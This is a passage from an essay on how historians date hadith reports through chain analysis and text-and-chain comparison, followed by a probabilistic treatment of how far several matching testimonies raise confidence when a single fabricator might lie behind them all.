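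Little answers that Muslims already revered the Prophet's example in the Umayyad period, which ended in 750. He finds it hard to believe that thousands of useful reports circulated for generations while jurists, judges and rebels did not use them. This is a fair reply to El Shamsy, although it holds only if people who revered Muhammad's example would have looked for it in individual reports. One jurist's failure to cite a hadith is weak evidence that it did not yet exist. Schacht himself found a hadith that Malik knew and his contemporary Abu Yusuf did not. The inference is strongest when several jurists from one city fail to use a hadith that would have helped them and that supposedly came from their own teachers.

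### The common link and the single strand

Schacht's other dating method used the shape of the chains. Suppose a hadith appears in ten collections, each with its own chain. If we trace the ten chains backwards, they often meet at one person, usually someone active in the eighth century. He is the *common link*, the earliest transmitter from whom the surviving chains branch out. A single line of names, called a *single strand*, runs from him back to Muhammad.

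*The Common Link and its Relation to Hadith Terminology* (2020) quotes Schacht's view that a common link, a transmitter who appears in all or most of a hadith's chains, is "a strong indication" that the hadith originated in that person's time. Schacht thought the common link had created the hadith, or at least given it its chain, and that the earlier names in the chain were fictitious. Muslim scholars had noticed the pattern long before. Al-Tirmidhi referred to such hadiths as "the traditions of" whoever the common link was, but he did not conclude that the person had invented them.

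Gautier Juynboll, a Dutch scholar who developed Schacht's method, asked why Muhammad would have told something important to only one Companion, and why that Companion would have told only one Follower. *The Differences in Historical Methodology Between Juynboll and Motzki Related to Hadith* (Ayaz, 2015) summarizes his view that a link in a chain becomes historically credible only when several people report from the same person. He regarded everything behind this common link as invented. Some hadiths also have a chain that bypasses the common link and reaches that person's source or another Companion. Juynboll called these "diving" chains and considered them forgeries too.

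Motzki replied that we should expect single strands. Few students become teachers, so most of what a teacher says survives through one or two people, if at all. When Muslims first began to name their sources, one chain was enough. Motzki also objected to Juynboll's standard that genuine hadiths always passed from one person to many. If they did, each common link would have had many students, who in turn had many students, and there would be thousands of chains by the fourth or fifth generation, but there are few. He concluded that common links were the first people to collect hadiths systematically and teach them to classes, which would explain why the chains fan out from them.

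The hadith scholar Mustafa al-Azami supports this reading with a thought experiment in *On Schacht's Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (2004). If Malik's *Muwatta'*, an early law book that survives, had been lost, we would find its contents scattered through later collections, with all the chains passing through Malik. Schacht's reasoning would then lead us to call those chains forgeries. The example shows that a common link can be a real teacher with a real book. But Schacht could agree, because he doubted the names *behind* the common link, and we cannot learn from the book whether Malik's sources really said what he attributes to them.

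Little distinguishes five possibilities for how the common link produced his hadith. He may have started from a finished report or from loose stories and rumours, and in either case he may have named his informant correctly or incorrectly. Or he may have started from only his own opinion, in which case any source he named was false. Schacht's position also allows for the use of older material. He thought, for example, that the common link Ibn Abi Dhi'b originated the Medinan version of one hadith but not the legal maxim in it.

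Scholars on both sides agree that the wording is usually the common link's own, since people in that period passed on reports orally and in paraphrase. They disagree about whether to believe him when he names his source. Little thinks the dates are a reason to doubt the common link. Muslims began to name sources in the 680s and 690s at the earliest, and the practice became common only after about 718. By then, the Companions and the older Followers were dead. A common link who needed a full chain in 740 could no longer ask his informants where they had heard something.

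Motzki accepted this chronology. He held that collectors could have remembered their own informants or written the names down, but he conceded that a collector might have inserted the name that seemed most likely to him. That concession leaves little disagreement about the older part of the chain. A single strand may be correct in a particular case, but this can't be confirmed from the chain alone.

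### How one source turns into three

In 1981, Michael Cook, a British historian of early Islam, raised the possibility that the common link never heard the report, which is a problem for both critics and historians. The cause is *spread of chains*, the creation of extra chains for an existing report, which makes one source look like several. Little describes a version that he credits to Christopher Melchert. In the table, A, B and C are scholars of about the same age, and T is a respected teacher from an earlier generation.

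| Scholar | Where he got the report | Whom he names as his source |
|---|---|---|
| A | Made it up | T |
| B | Heard it from A | T |
| C | Heard it from B | T |

A invented the report and passed it to B, who passed it to C, but each claimed to have heard it directly from T. Later collectors would conclude that three of T's students had independently remembered the same saying, and T would become the report's common link. A historian who followed Schacht would date the report to T's lifetime, which is too early.

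The comparison that exposed Abu Isma does not work against spread. A critic who doubts A will ask whether T's other students know the report, as *i'tibar* requires, and will find that B and C do. This false agreement also improves the grades of all three men. Al-Bukhari seems to have had something like spread in mind when he suspected that Qatada had taken a report from Ata al-Khurasani and not from the teacher he named.

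Only A has to lie outright. B and C merely leave out the person who told them, which is tadlis, and if they say "from T" they have not strictly claimed to have heard T say it. They have ordinary reasons to leave A out, since A may have a bad reputation and a chain straight to T is shorter and more impressive than one through a contemporary.

If B also changes the wording, or C retells the story from memory, the three versions will differ somewhat and look even more like independent recollections, so a checker cannot rule out copying just because the texts are not identical.

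### Could forgery have happened on such a scale?

Al-Azami argued that the modern theory, in which scholars invented their chains in the eighth century, required an impossible amount of cooperation, because people scattered across the Islamic world would have had to agree on a great many chains without modern communications. This is a good objection to a conspiracy, but invented chains could have spread without one. Each borrower had to meet only the person he borrowed from, and al-Azami himself describes scholars travelling widely to collect knowledge.

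Al-Azami is more persuasive on individual cases. Schacht cited a report in which Urwa ibn al-Zubayr describes the caliph Umar coming down from the pulpit and prostrating himself, "and the people prostrated themselves together with him." Some old copies of Malik's *Muwatta'* have "we" instead of "the people", which Urwa could not have said because he was born after Umar's death. Schacht took "we" to be the original wording and concluded that someone had composed the text first and attached Urwa's name to it afterwards. A copying mistake is the better explanation. Al-Azami found "the people" in the version of Ma'mar, an older contemporary of Malik, and in the versions of two of Malik's own students. He adds that a copyist could have produced "we" by dropping a single letter in the Arabic script.

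Another case is a story that Umar picked bugs off his camel during a pilgrimage. Two of Malik's students name different men as Malik's source for it, which Schacht put down to carelessness. But Ibn Uyayna had the story from one of these men and Abd al-Razzaq had it from the other, neither through Malik, so Malik had probably heard it from both. Al-Azami's examples show that Schacht was too quick to treat variation between chains as evidence of invention. But hardly anyone had a motive to forge a story about camel bugs, so these cases are weaker evidence about hadiths on disputed points of law or doctrine.

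Motzki replied to Cook that spread might have been possible without being common. He also argued that hadith scholars kept watch on one another. According to Ayaz, he thought this would have prevented forgery on the scale that Schacht's followers assumed. Little rejects this defence because so much early testimony describes fabrication and dishonest transmission.

That testimony shows that people did each of the things in the table. Abu Isma falsely credited a famous teacher, the men who stole the notebook on reason gave one text several chains, and nearly every transmitter concealed a source at some time. But it doesn't show how often these practices combined to produce a false common link, and neither side has a figure for that. The critics' records can't supply one, because the critics would have recorded a successful spread as corroboration. Motzki's solution was to compare the wording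 of the versions with their chains.

The critics knew that chains were growing backwards. *Critical Rigor vs. Juridical Pragmatism* (Brown, 2007) examines their books on hidden defects from the ninth century to the fourteenth. The critics treated backward growth as a kind of "addition" (*ziyada*), in which a transmitter adds something that other versions lack, in this case the Prophet's name. Well into the eleventh century, many hadiths still circulated both in versions attributed to the Prophet and in versions whose chains stopped at a later Muslim. Some critics believed that certain hadiths in the most revered collections were really the words of other early Muslims. Al-Daraqutni, for example, believed this of the report about seeing God on the Day of Judgment.

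This evidence weakens the suggestion that hostile outsiders invented the idea of backward growth. It also counts against Schacht's more sweeping conclusions, because the scholars whom backward growth supposedly fooled were documenting it. Even so, the critics and Schacht would sometimes have disagreed about which version was original. If eight respected transmitters traced a saying to Muhammad and two traced it to a Companion, a critic would tend to follow the majority. Schacht would have suspected the eight of improving the chain, and if they had copied from one another, their agreement would not be independent evidence.

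Brown finds that mainstream Sunni jurists settled such conflicts in the eleventh century by always accepting the version attributed to the Prophet. A few hadith scholars have objected ever since. Under the jurists' rule, one person who added the Prophet's name to a chain would prevail over any number of people who had left it out.

### Dates that may come from the chains

Biographical dates seem to be an independent way to test a chain. Critics compared a teacher's date of death with the student's age and checked whether the two had been in the same place. If the teacher died before the student was born, the chain is broken.

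The test is circular if, as Melchert suspects, scholars often took the dates from the chains. Suppose C is listed in a chain as having heard a report from T. A biographer who knows nothing about T's life reads the chain, infers that T was still alive when C was a student, and estimates a date of death to match. Centuries later, someone looks up T in the biographer's dictionary and finds that C could have met him. If A had invented the chain, the date would now seem to support it, even though the date came from the chain.

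Melchert's suspicion is hard to test, because a dictionary entry rarely shows how the author arrived at a date. But al-Bukhari's dictionary gave so few dates that later writers had many to fill in. The lifespans are another reason for suspicion. Little notes that a surprising number of early transmitters supposedly lived to a great age. Someone in 750 who had to connect himself to Muhammad, who died in 632, through just two people needed both of them to live long. A few no doubt did, but when so many long lives are reported, the ages may have been derived from the chains.

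Al-Azami defends many of the chains that Schacht attacked with this kind of evidence. When Malik says that two men both got the camel story from Muhammad ibn Ibrahim al-Taymi, al-Azami gives all three men's dates, notes that they lived in Medina, and asks whether it is improbable that they met. He takes the two men's dates from a biographical dictionary by Ibn Hajar, who died in 1449, some seven hundred years after the events. Even if the dates are right, they show only that the men could have met, which a careful forger would have made sure of.

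Checking that a transmitter existed raises the same difficulty. The critics required that two well-known people had narrated from him, which would have excluded someone like Ja'far ibn Hamid, who is known only through al-Tabarani. But suppose A invents both a saying and the teacher he claims to have heard it from, and B hides that he heard it from A and cites the same teacher. If A and B are both well known, the invented teacher meets the requirement.

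Some biographical facts are harder to derive from a chain. Schacht suspected that one invented name lay behind two similar stories in Malik's work about a slave who bewitched one of Muhammad's widows. Hafsa has the slave killed in one story, and Aisha sells the slave in the other. Both informants are named Muhammad ibn Abd al-Rahman, but they have different grandfathers. Al-Azami answers that any telephone directory lists people with the same name, and that one of these two men was governor of Yamama, in central Arabia, under the caliph Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz. Nobody could have worked out a governorship from a chain of names, so it is good evidence that this man existed, though not that he told Malik the story.

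## Can comparing texts with chains expose a forged chain?

A forger who invents a chain also needs a text, and he often takes it from somebody else. If he keeps that person's wording but credits another teacher, the wording and the chain indicate different sources. *Text-and-chain analysis*, which specialists call isnad-cum-matn analysis, looks for such conflicts. Motzki and Gregor Schoeler, an Arabist at the University of Basel, developed it in the 1990s. It can expose some false chains, but it is much less effective when the forger retold the report in his own words.

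### How the comparison works

The procedure, which Motzki explains in *Analysing Muslim Traditions* (Motzki, Boekhoff-van der Voort and Anthony, 2010), comes down to six steps.

1. Collect every surviving version of the report that has a chain. Late collections matter too, because they sometimes preserve material from early books that have disappeared.
2. Map the chains and mark the people at whom they meet. Besides the common link there may be *partial common links*, later transmitters from whom several of the chains branch out again.
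3. Group the texts by their wording, their details and the order of events.
4. Compare the two groupings. If people really passed the report on as the chains say, versions that share a transmitter should resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.
5. Reconstruct the common link's version from what the branches share. Where one version differs from two or more others, follow the majority.
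6. Date the report to the years when the common link was teaching.

Steps two and three can come in either order. Little (2023), in *A Summary of my PhD Research on the Aisha Hadith*, describes starting with either the texts or the chains and then checking one against the other.

Motzki's study of a hadith about alms shows what a match looks like. The hadith says that Muhammad imposed a measure of dates or barley on every free man and slave at the end of Ramadan. Its chains run through Nafi', a freedman in Medina, who said he got it from his patron, the Companion Ibn Umar. Juynboll had argued that Nafi's student Malik put the hadith into circulation, and that later collectors or their teachers forged the chains through Nafi's other students. If so, the other students' texts should look like adaptations of Malik's.

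Motzki compared the texts that survive under the names of eleven of Nafi's students. Versions under the same name closely resembled one another, even in different books, while versions under different names differed considerably. For example, Malik's text applies the duty to "male or female" and limits it to Muslims, while Ubayd Allah ibn Umar's applies it to "minor or adult" without that limit. Motzki concluded that eight of the eleven had really taught the texts under their names, and that the rule itself went back to Nafi'.

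One of the remaining three, Ibn Abi Rawwad, also cited Nafi', but most of his wording comes from a different hadith about the same alms, which others transmitted from the Companion Abu Sa'id al-Khudri. His text then has a remark about wheat that resembles one in the version of Ayyub, another of Nafi's students. Motzki was certain that this mixture did not come from Nafi'. The comparison exposed a false chain, but it could not show whether someone had lied or had muddled two hadiths.

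### What a forger would have to imitate

If people had attached names to a single text at random, we would not expect the versions under one name to resemble each other. A forger adding a false version to Ubayd Allah's branch would have to know that this branch includes the words "minor or adult" and copy them. A forger inventing a whole branch would have to keep what Nafi's students had in common, add peculiarities of his own, and get them into several books by separate routes. Juynboll suspected that collectors slightly altered the wording of their forgeries to avoid detection. But one collector's alterations would appear only in his own book and in books that drew on it.

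Eighth-century forgers could not prepare for this test because nobody had thought of it. A forger who knew the test and had all the versions could write a new one consistent with them.

Spread of chains can pass the test without any such preparation. If Ubayd Allah took the hadith from Malik, reworded it and credited it to Nafi', the wording would still match the chains, because transmission from Ubayd Allah onwards is real and his students' versions would share his peculiarities.

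Motzki accepts that evidence of what the students taught does not show where they got it. He rules out borrowing from Malik mainly because the texts differ too much. That depends on his judgement of how much a borrower would change, and Motzki himself thinks that people who retold reports from memory changed them a good deal.

### The debtor whom Muhammad sold

Motzki's most detailed demonstration concerns a man called Surraq, a nickname that means something like "arch-rogue". In the fullest version, Surraq buys two camels from a Bedouin, takes him home to fetch the money, and slips out the back. The Bedouin catches him and brings him before Muhammad. Since Surraq cannot pay, Muhammad tells the Bedouin to sell him. People offer to buy Surraq to free him, which would earn them merit with God. The Bedouin answers that he needs the merit as much as they do, and frees Surraq himself.

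The story matters to historians of law because the later legal schools agreed that nobody could enslave a free person for debt. Irene Schneider, a German scholar of Islamic law, analysed the story in a 1999 book. She found twelve versions with chains, and Motzki added four. The table shows the main versions.

| Who spread the version | Whom he cited | What the debtor owed |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Zanji of Mecca (d. 796–797) | Zayd ibn Aslam, from Ibn al-Baylamani, from Surraq | The price of two camels |
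| Abd al-Samad of Basra (d. 821–822) | Ibn Dinar, from Zayd ibn Aslam, from Surraq | Other people's money |
| Two sons of Zayd ibn Aslam | Zayd, from Surraq | The price of camels |
| Ibn Lahi'a of Egypt (d. 790–791) | Bakr ibn Sawada, through others | The price of textiles |
| Hammad ibn al-Ja'd of Basra | Qatada, through two Egyptians | Borrowed money |

The chains of the first three versions all lead to Zayd ibn Aslam, a scholar of Medina who died in 753–754. The versions contain the same seven episodes in the same order but differ in many details. Motzki concluded that none of the three was the model for another and that all came from Zayd, who must have been telling the story by about 750.

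Motzki then reconstructed Zayd's version. The accounts from al-Zanji and Zayd's sons both mention camels and place the meeting with Surraq in "Egypt". Only Abd al-Samad's account has money and "Alexandria", so Motzki treated those details as later changes. He also used the majority rule to identify an altered chain. Abd al-Samad and the sons agree that Zayd heard the story from Surraq himself, and only al-Zanji puts Ibn al-Baylamani between them. Motzki inferred that al-Zanji doubted that Zayd could have met a Companion and so added Ibn al-Baylamani.

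In Hammad's version the chain conflicts with the text. An unnamed man comes to Medina and says that money will arrive for him. He borrows a lot, squanders it and is caught, and Muhammad has him sold. In Abd al-Samad's version, Surraq tells the same story about himself, in the same order and in similar words. Yet Hammad's chain includes neither Abd al-Samad nor Zayd, and leads to Egypt. Motzki thought Hammad's text was a summary of Abd al-Samad's version with the wrong chain attached. He blamed Hammad because, according to the biographical dictionaries, Hammad's notes were such a mess that he could no longer tell his hadiths apart.

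Schneider, by contrast, took the same evidence to mean that Hammad's version was among the oldest, partly because its chain is incomplete. She thought the story began in Egypt and that Zayd later revised it in Medina. She asked why a forger would replace a respectable Medinan chain with a defective Egyptian one. Motzki replied that he had meant a mistake, not a forgery.

The shared wording cannot settle this, since it shows that two versions are connected but not which came first. Motzki's better argument is that two other versions support Abd al-Samad's chain as far as Zayd, while nothing supports Hammad's. Schneider also disputed part of this, suspecting that al-Zanji got the story from Zayd's sons and left out their names. If she was right, the case for Zayd has two independent supports instead of three. Motzki again replied that the texts were too different.

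Motzki said that the method had given nearly all it could once he reached Zayd. He went further anyway, but said that his conclusions there were less certain. Ibn Lahi'a's version doesn't pass through Zayd, but it has the debt, the judgement, the haggling and the release in the same order. The creditor narrates the end of it, whereas Surraq tells the story in Zayd's version. Motzki proposed that the two versions went back to different people who had been involved in a real event in Medina. To bring the versions closer together, he suggested that someone had misread the Arabic word for camels as the word for textiles.

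Motzki also had to show that Zayd could have met Surraq. He supposed that Surraq was about 18 when Muhammad sold him and about 81 when he met the teenage Zayd around 690. Schneider thought Surraq was a fictional character named after his crime, and cited Ibn Hajar's statement that Surraq died before 656. Motzki was right that Ibn Hajar, who wrote in the fifteenth century, is weak evidence for when Surraq died. But Motzki's figures show only that the meeting was possible, and they make the chain depend on one more very long life.

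Schneider accused Motzki of confusing a vivid story with an authentic one. He answered that he was trying to date the story, and that the method is meant to establish how much of a report can be traced back and how far. He has the stronger case on dating, because three branches support a date of about 750. This shows that people were telling the story more than a century after the supposed sale. Text-and-chain analysis cannot show that the sale happened or test the names between Zayd and the event.

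### How far back does it reach?

A similar dispute concerns Urwa ibn al-Zubayr (died around 712), one of the first people to teach about Muhammad's life. He was a nephew of Muhammad's wife Aisha and could have questioned her, so historians would gain a great deal from recovering what he taught. Schoeler and the Islamicist Andreas Görke argued that historians could recover at least the outline of his teaching on several major episodes. Their evidence came largely from two lines of transmission, one through Urwa's son Hisham and one through his student al-Zuhri.

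Stephen Shoemaker, a historian of early Islam, accepted that many of these accounts went back to al-Zuhri, who died in 742. He generally found the last step, back to Urwa, unconvincing because there were too few chains. Like Juynboll, he wanted a dense network with several partial common links.

Görke, Motzki and Schoeler (2012), in *First-Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad?*, replied that he applied this standard inconsistently. He sometimes accepted the two lines as enough to show that a tradition was probably Urwa's, and sometimes called the same two lines too few. They also accused him of attacking claims they had not made. He had spent nine pages arguing that a story about Abu Bakr's protector could not be traced to Urwa, when Görke and Schoeler had said only that it was difficult to tell.

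Their positive argument is that nobody seems to have forged reports in Urwa's name systematically. No report from him survives about Muhammad's birth, his night journey or the rebuilding of the Ka'ba, all tempting subjects for a forger. They also point to a story about a Muslim accidentally killed by his own side at the battle of Uhud, which reaches Urwa by both lines and would have embarrassed early Muslims. These are good reasons to doubt wholesale invention, but they don't rule out additions to particular stories.

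The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. On Muhammad's emigration to Medina, Shoemaker concedes "a slim core of tradition that might be associated with" Urwa. Görke and colleagues claim a four-part outline: the harassment of Muslims in Mecca, the flight of some to Abyssinia, the departure of many others for Medina, and Muhammad's own journey there with Abu Bakr. They agree that many of the details may be later. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether Hisham and al-Zuhri are independent witnesses.

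Little studied the hadith that says Aisha was six or seven when she married Muhammad and nine when they consummated the marriage. Brown had expected text-and-chain analysis to date the hadith to Aisha's own lifetime. Little collected more than two hundred versions and carried out the analysis. The earliest people to whom he could trace the hadith had died between 761 and 779, roughly 80 to 100 years after Aisha's death in about 678.

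Brown's expectation would hold if the many chains that reach Aisha or Urwa without passing through Hisham were independent, but Little found that they were not. The versions attributed to al-Zuhri, for example, disagreed with one another and seemed to be borrowed from two other transmitters. The other versions attributed to Urwa seemed to derive from Hisham's. That left only Hisham's word that he had heard the report from his father.

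Little concluded that Hisham created the report in Kufa between 754 and 765, probably to defend his great-aunt against early Shiite hostility. Text-and-chain analysis led Little only to five common links, and he needed other arguments to choose Hisham from among them. Hisham's vague "six or seven" could explain how the more definite versions arose, nearly all early transmission took place in Iraq, and the early books from Medina do not contain the report. A historian who distrusts arguments from silence could accept all of Little's groupings and still doubt that Hisham invented the report.

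Specialists can also disagree when they apply the method to the same texts. Pavel Pavlovitch used it to study *kalala*, an obscure word in the Qur'an's inheritance rules, and sorted the traditions about it into 29 clusters. He usually disregarded single strands unless other evidence supported them. Scheiner (2019), in *Isnād-cum-matn Analysis and Kalāla*, trusts them more. He lists fifteen places where he would have identified a common link or partial common link that Pavlovitch did not, and he expects many of the clusters to be older than Pavlovitch thought.

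They also measure a transmitter's career differently. Pavlovitch mostly counts the last forty or fifty years of a common link's life, while Scheiner has used 25 years. That difference matters when deciding whether a report predates a particular controversy. The disagreement over single strands is more serious, because it makes the date depend partly on how far the historian already trusted the chains.

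In this method, a historian draws one family tree from the chains and another from the texts, and compares them. Leube (2026), in *Conceptionalizing the Process of Transmission of Muslim Cultural Memories*, describes it as a form of textual criticism, in which an editor works out how the surviving manuscripts of a book descend from one another. He raises three challenges to core assumptions of the method, and thinks its users must either account for them or adopt a new approach, which he calls "Isnād-and-Matn Analysis".

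One difficulty with such trees is *contamination*, where a copy draws on more than one source. A simple family tree gives each version one parent, but hadith scholars often heard the same report from several teachers and could combine the versions. Motzki noticed a probable case in the alms hadith, where one version of Malik's text has the phrase "minor or adult", apparently from Ubayd Allah's branch. He could recognise it because versions from both branches survive. If the versions from Ubayd Allah's branch had been lost, the phrase would have looked like one transmitter's own addition.

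### A test on prophecies with known dates

To find out how often these methods give the right date, historians need reports they can date without the chains, such as some prophecies. If a prediction attributed to Muhammad describes events accurately up to a certain year and then goes wrong, somebody probably composed it around that year. Historians can then compare that year with the date they get from the common link.

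Michael Cook tried this in *Eschatology and the Dating of Tradition* (1992), using three prophecies about the end of the world. The results counted against dating by the common link. Görke and colleagues report that Shoemaker uses these results as key evidence that dating by chains "often fails to provide an accurate date".

Cook himself acknowledged problems with the material, and Görke found more when he re-examined it. Görke concluded that the three prophecies were unsuitable for chain analysis. For other traditions, which circulated more widely and appear in a greater range of sources, he found that the chains could give the same date as the content.

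Görke's restriction makes sense, because a common link is hard to identify in a report with few chains. But he proposed it after seeing Cook's results, and it makes the method harder to prove wrong. Three prophecies are too few to give an error rate. Cook was also testing Schacht's use of the common link, without the systematic comparison of wording that Motzki and Schoeler later added. A better test would use many more prophecies, set the minimum number of chains in advance, and withhold the expected dates from the people analysing the wording and chains.

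## How much should several matching chains raise our confidence?

Matching chains are strong evidence if they are independent. If one person might have supplied all of them, they can raise our confidence only up to a limit. That limit depends on how likely that is, and finding more chains does not change it. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from a long debate over whether testimony can establish a miracle.

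### A single chain

Suppose a claim passes through four transmitters, each with a 95% chance of passing it on faithfully. Assume also that one transmitter's failure makes another's no more or less likely. By the *product rule*, the chance that all four are faithful is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. The English bishop George Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), compared this loss of certainty to compound interest. At 6% a year, money due in twelve years is worth about half as much today. Likewise, if each transmitter preserves 100/106 of the certainty he receives, about half is left after twelve transmitters.

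The *weakest-link rule*, which Raja uses, gives a chain the rating of its worst transmitter, so the four-link chain scores 0.95. The rule ignores length, so a chain of twelve such transmitters would also score 0.95, although the chance that all twelve are faithful is only 54%. Raja notes the related problem that passing a claim twice through the same error-prone program does not lower the score.

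The product rule is exact only if failures are independent. If the four transmitters always fail on the same occasions, the chance that all are faithful is 0.95. If they never fail on the same occasion, it is 1 − (4 × 0.05), or 0.80. The weakest-link score is therefore the most optimistic figure the ratings allow. The weakest-link rule still makes sense for grades such as "reliable" and "weak", which can't be multiplied.

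Both rules concern whether the chain is faithful, but a claim can be true even if its chain is not. If 90% of claims with broken chains were true anyway, the four-link claim would have a 98% chance of being true (0.81 + 0.19 × 0.9). *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) makes the general point that a conclusion can have more support than the weakest link in its chain.

Forgery is a more serious problem for both rules, because the forger chooses the names. If he picks four men rated 0.99, the product is 0.96, and his invented chain scores better than the real one. The ratings describe how those men handled reports they received, but the men never received this one. A checker would have to multiply the score by the chance that the chain is real, which depends on whoever first put the names together.

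### Several independent chains

Hooper also had a rule for witnesses who agree. If each witness alone gives five-sixths of full certainty, the second supplies five-sixths of what the first leaves missing, so a doubt of 1/36 remains. A third reduces the doubt to 1/216. Hooper then combined his two rules and calculated that ten separate lines of transmission, each so long that only half its certainty is left, would together give a certainty of 1023/1024.

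This is much too generous if "half" means that each line is right half the time. Ten people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins are each right half the time, but their agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct. The strength of testimony depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more likely the testimony is if the claim is true than if it is false. We multiply our initial odds that the claim is true by this ratio. A coin-tosser's ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same.

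*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) describes a lottery with 100 tickets. A witness who tells the truth 75% of the time says that ticket 1 won. If it did, the chance of this testimony is 0.75. If another ticket won, the witness must be wrong and must also pick ticket 1 from 99 wrong answers, so the chance is 0.25/99. The testimony is therefore 297 times as likely if ticket 1 won. The odds that ticket 1 won start at 1 to 99, and the testimony raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If a second witness of the same kind independently names ticket 1, the odds rise to 891 to 1.

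McGrew points out that in 1783 the French mathematician Condorcet overlooked the many possible wrong answers. Condorcet's method would give a ratio of only 3 (0.75/0.25) and leave us about 3% confident that ticket 1 had won. In a sequel, *Suite du Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités* (1784), Condorcet observed that testimony strong enough to establish an ordinary fact could leave the probability of an extraordinary one well below one half. That can happen, but a lottery result is not an example.

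Two witnesses who name the same ticket are convincing because independent mistakes rarely match in detail. But their accounts would also match if one witness had copied the other's mistake. Detailed agreement is therefore good evidence that the accounts share a source, which may be the event itself or somebody's invention.

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that we should believe testimony to a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more improbable than the miracle. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, replied that enough independent witnesses could always meet this standard if each told the truth more often than not. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) explains the exchange. Babbage's mathematics is correct. If a witness is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their testimony multiplies the odds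 of a claim by 1.5, so thirty-five such witnesses who agree would make a one-in-a-million claim more likely than not, but only if they are independent.

### When one author may have supplied every chain

Suppose, as an invented example, that we initially think a claim is 10% likely to be true. If it is true, every chain we look for exists. If it is false, each chain has a 10% chance of existing through honest error. One chain is then ten times as likely to exist if the claim is true, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Each further independent chain multiplies that ratio by 10.

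Now let *f* be the probability that, if the claim is false, one fabricator has supplied all the chains. There are two ways for *n* chains to exist for a false claim:

- The fabricator made them. This has probability *f*, and all *n* chains are then certain to exist.
- There is no fabricator, and *n* honest errors happen to coincide. This has probability (1 − *f*) × 0.1ⁿ.

If the claim is false, the total probability of seeing *n* matching chains is *f* + (1 − *f*)0.1ⁿ. If the claim is true, the chains are certain to exist, so the likelihood ratio is 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)0.1ⁿ). The table compares independent chains with chains that have a 5% chance of a common fabricator.

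| Matching chains | Ratio if independent | Resulting belief | Ratio if *f* = 0.05 | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 53% | 6.9 | 43% |
| 2 | 100 | 92% | 16.8 | 65% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99% | 19.6 | 69% |
| Unlimited | No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 20 | Approaches 69% |

To get the belief for two chains in the last column, we start with odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Multiplying by 16.8 gives odds of 16.8 to 9, and 16.8/25.8 is 65%.

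As the number of chains grows, 0.1ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the ratio approaches 1/*f*, which is 20 here. Extra chains make honest error less plausible, but they don't rule out a fabricator. If the claim is false, the chance that a fabricator produced the chains is about one in three with one chain and 98% with three.

A checker who already has three matching chains should therefore look for a common author before looking for a fourth chain. If that search halves *f* to 0.025, belief rises from 69% to 81%, which no number of further chains could achieve. If someone will always supply the chains when the claim is false, *f* is 1. The chains are then as easily produced for a false claim as for a true one, so the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 10%, however good the names in them are.

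*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same limit in a program that tests whether a large number is prime, as some encryption requires. Each run of the test wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so without memory faults the error after *k* runs would be at most 1/4ᵏ. But a stray memory fault could make the program pass every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, and repeating the test cannot bring the error below that. Their formula for the error has the same form as *f* + (1 − *f*)0.1ⁿ, with the memory fault in place of the fabricator.

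More agreement can even lower our confidence. In another of Gunn and colleagues' examples, witnesses at a fair police line-up pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, and there 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If we start from even odds, three unanimous witnesses make us about 94% sure of his guilt, but ten make us only about 59% sure, because ten witnesses would hardly ever agree at a fair line-up, even about a guilty man.

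In the table above, a true claim always leaves every chain, so the table cannot show a fall like this. Real transmission is less complete. Motzki argued that most of what a teacher said survived through one or two students at best. If he was right, an early saying with chains from all the teacher's students may deserve some suspicion.

### What independence requires

Chains can agree for a bad reason even if nobody fabricated them. Chains are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, finding one does not change the chance of finding another. The chains in the example are not independent when *f* is 0.05. If the claim is false, the chance of finding a chain is 14.5% at first, 41% once we have found one, and 86% once we have found two. The third chain adds little evidence because we would probably find it even if the claim were false.

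In *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), Ahmed argues that even witnesses who have never communicated can fail this test. He imagines a stage surrounded by sealed cells, with an honest and sceptical observer in each. All of them report that a man walked across a tank of water. They cannot have colluded, but a good enough conjuring trick would have fooled them all, so their reports do not change the odds between a miracle and a trick. Another spectator's report would not change those odds either, though a report from someone who had inspected the tank from below might.

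With real witnesses, it is also hard to tell whether they influenced one another. Millican (2013) recounts how the philosopher John Earman used multiple witnesses as a counterexample to Hume, and objects that Earman mostly ignored how anyone could know the witnesses were independent. Sometimes we don't have the witnesses' own reports. Paul's first letter to the Corinthians says that more than 500 people saw Jesus after his resurrection, but Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this is one report about 500 witnesses rather than 500 reports.

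Dependent testimony still has some value. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish between sources that share evidence, sources that confer, and sources with similar backgrounds. In their example, two friends each predict a storm based on a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, the first friend's prediction raises our belief in a storm to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends used different forecasts, but to only 76% if they used the same one. When they share a forecast, the second friend's agreement makes it more likely that the first reported it correctly, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, so our belief can't pass 80% however many friends repeat it.

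In the same way, a hadith teacher's students can confirm what he said, but not that he was right about his own source.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, rejects arguments from agreement altogether. Hudson argues that, on the usual definition of independence, a scientist could repeat one experiment with trivial changes and raise support for a hypothesis to the maximum, which is absurd. But this example supports only the narrower conclusion that repeated runs of one experiment are not independent. They share its faults, so if the hypothesis is false, one positive result makes the next more likely. Hudson also discusses Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters is almost certain to be right if the group is large and each voter is better than chance. When a common cause misleads the voters, a large group can be less reliable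 than one person.

### Does error fall as pⁿ?

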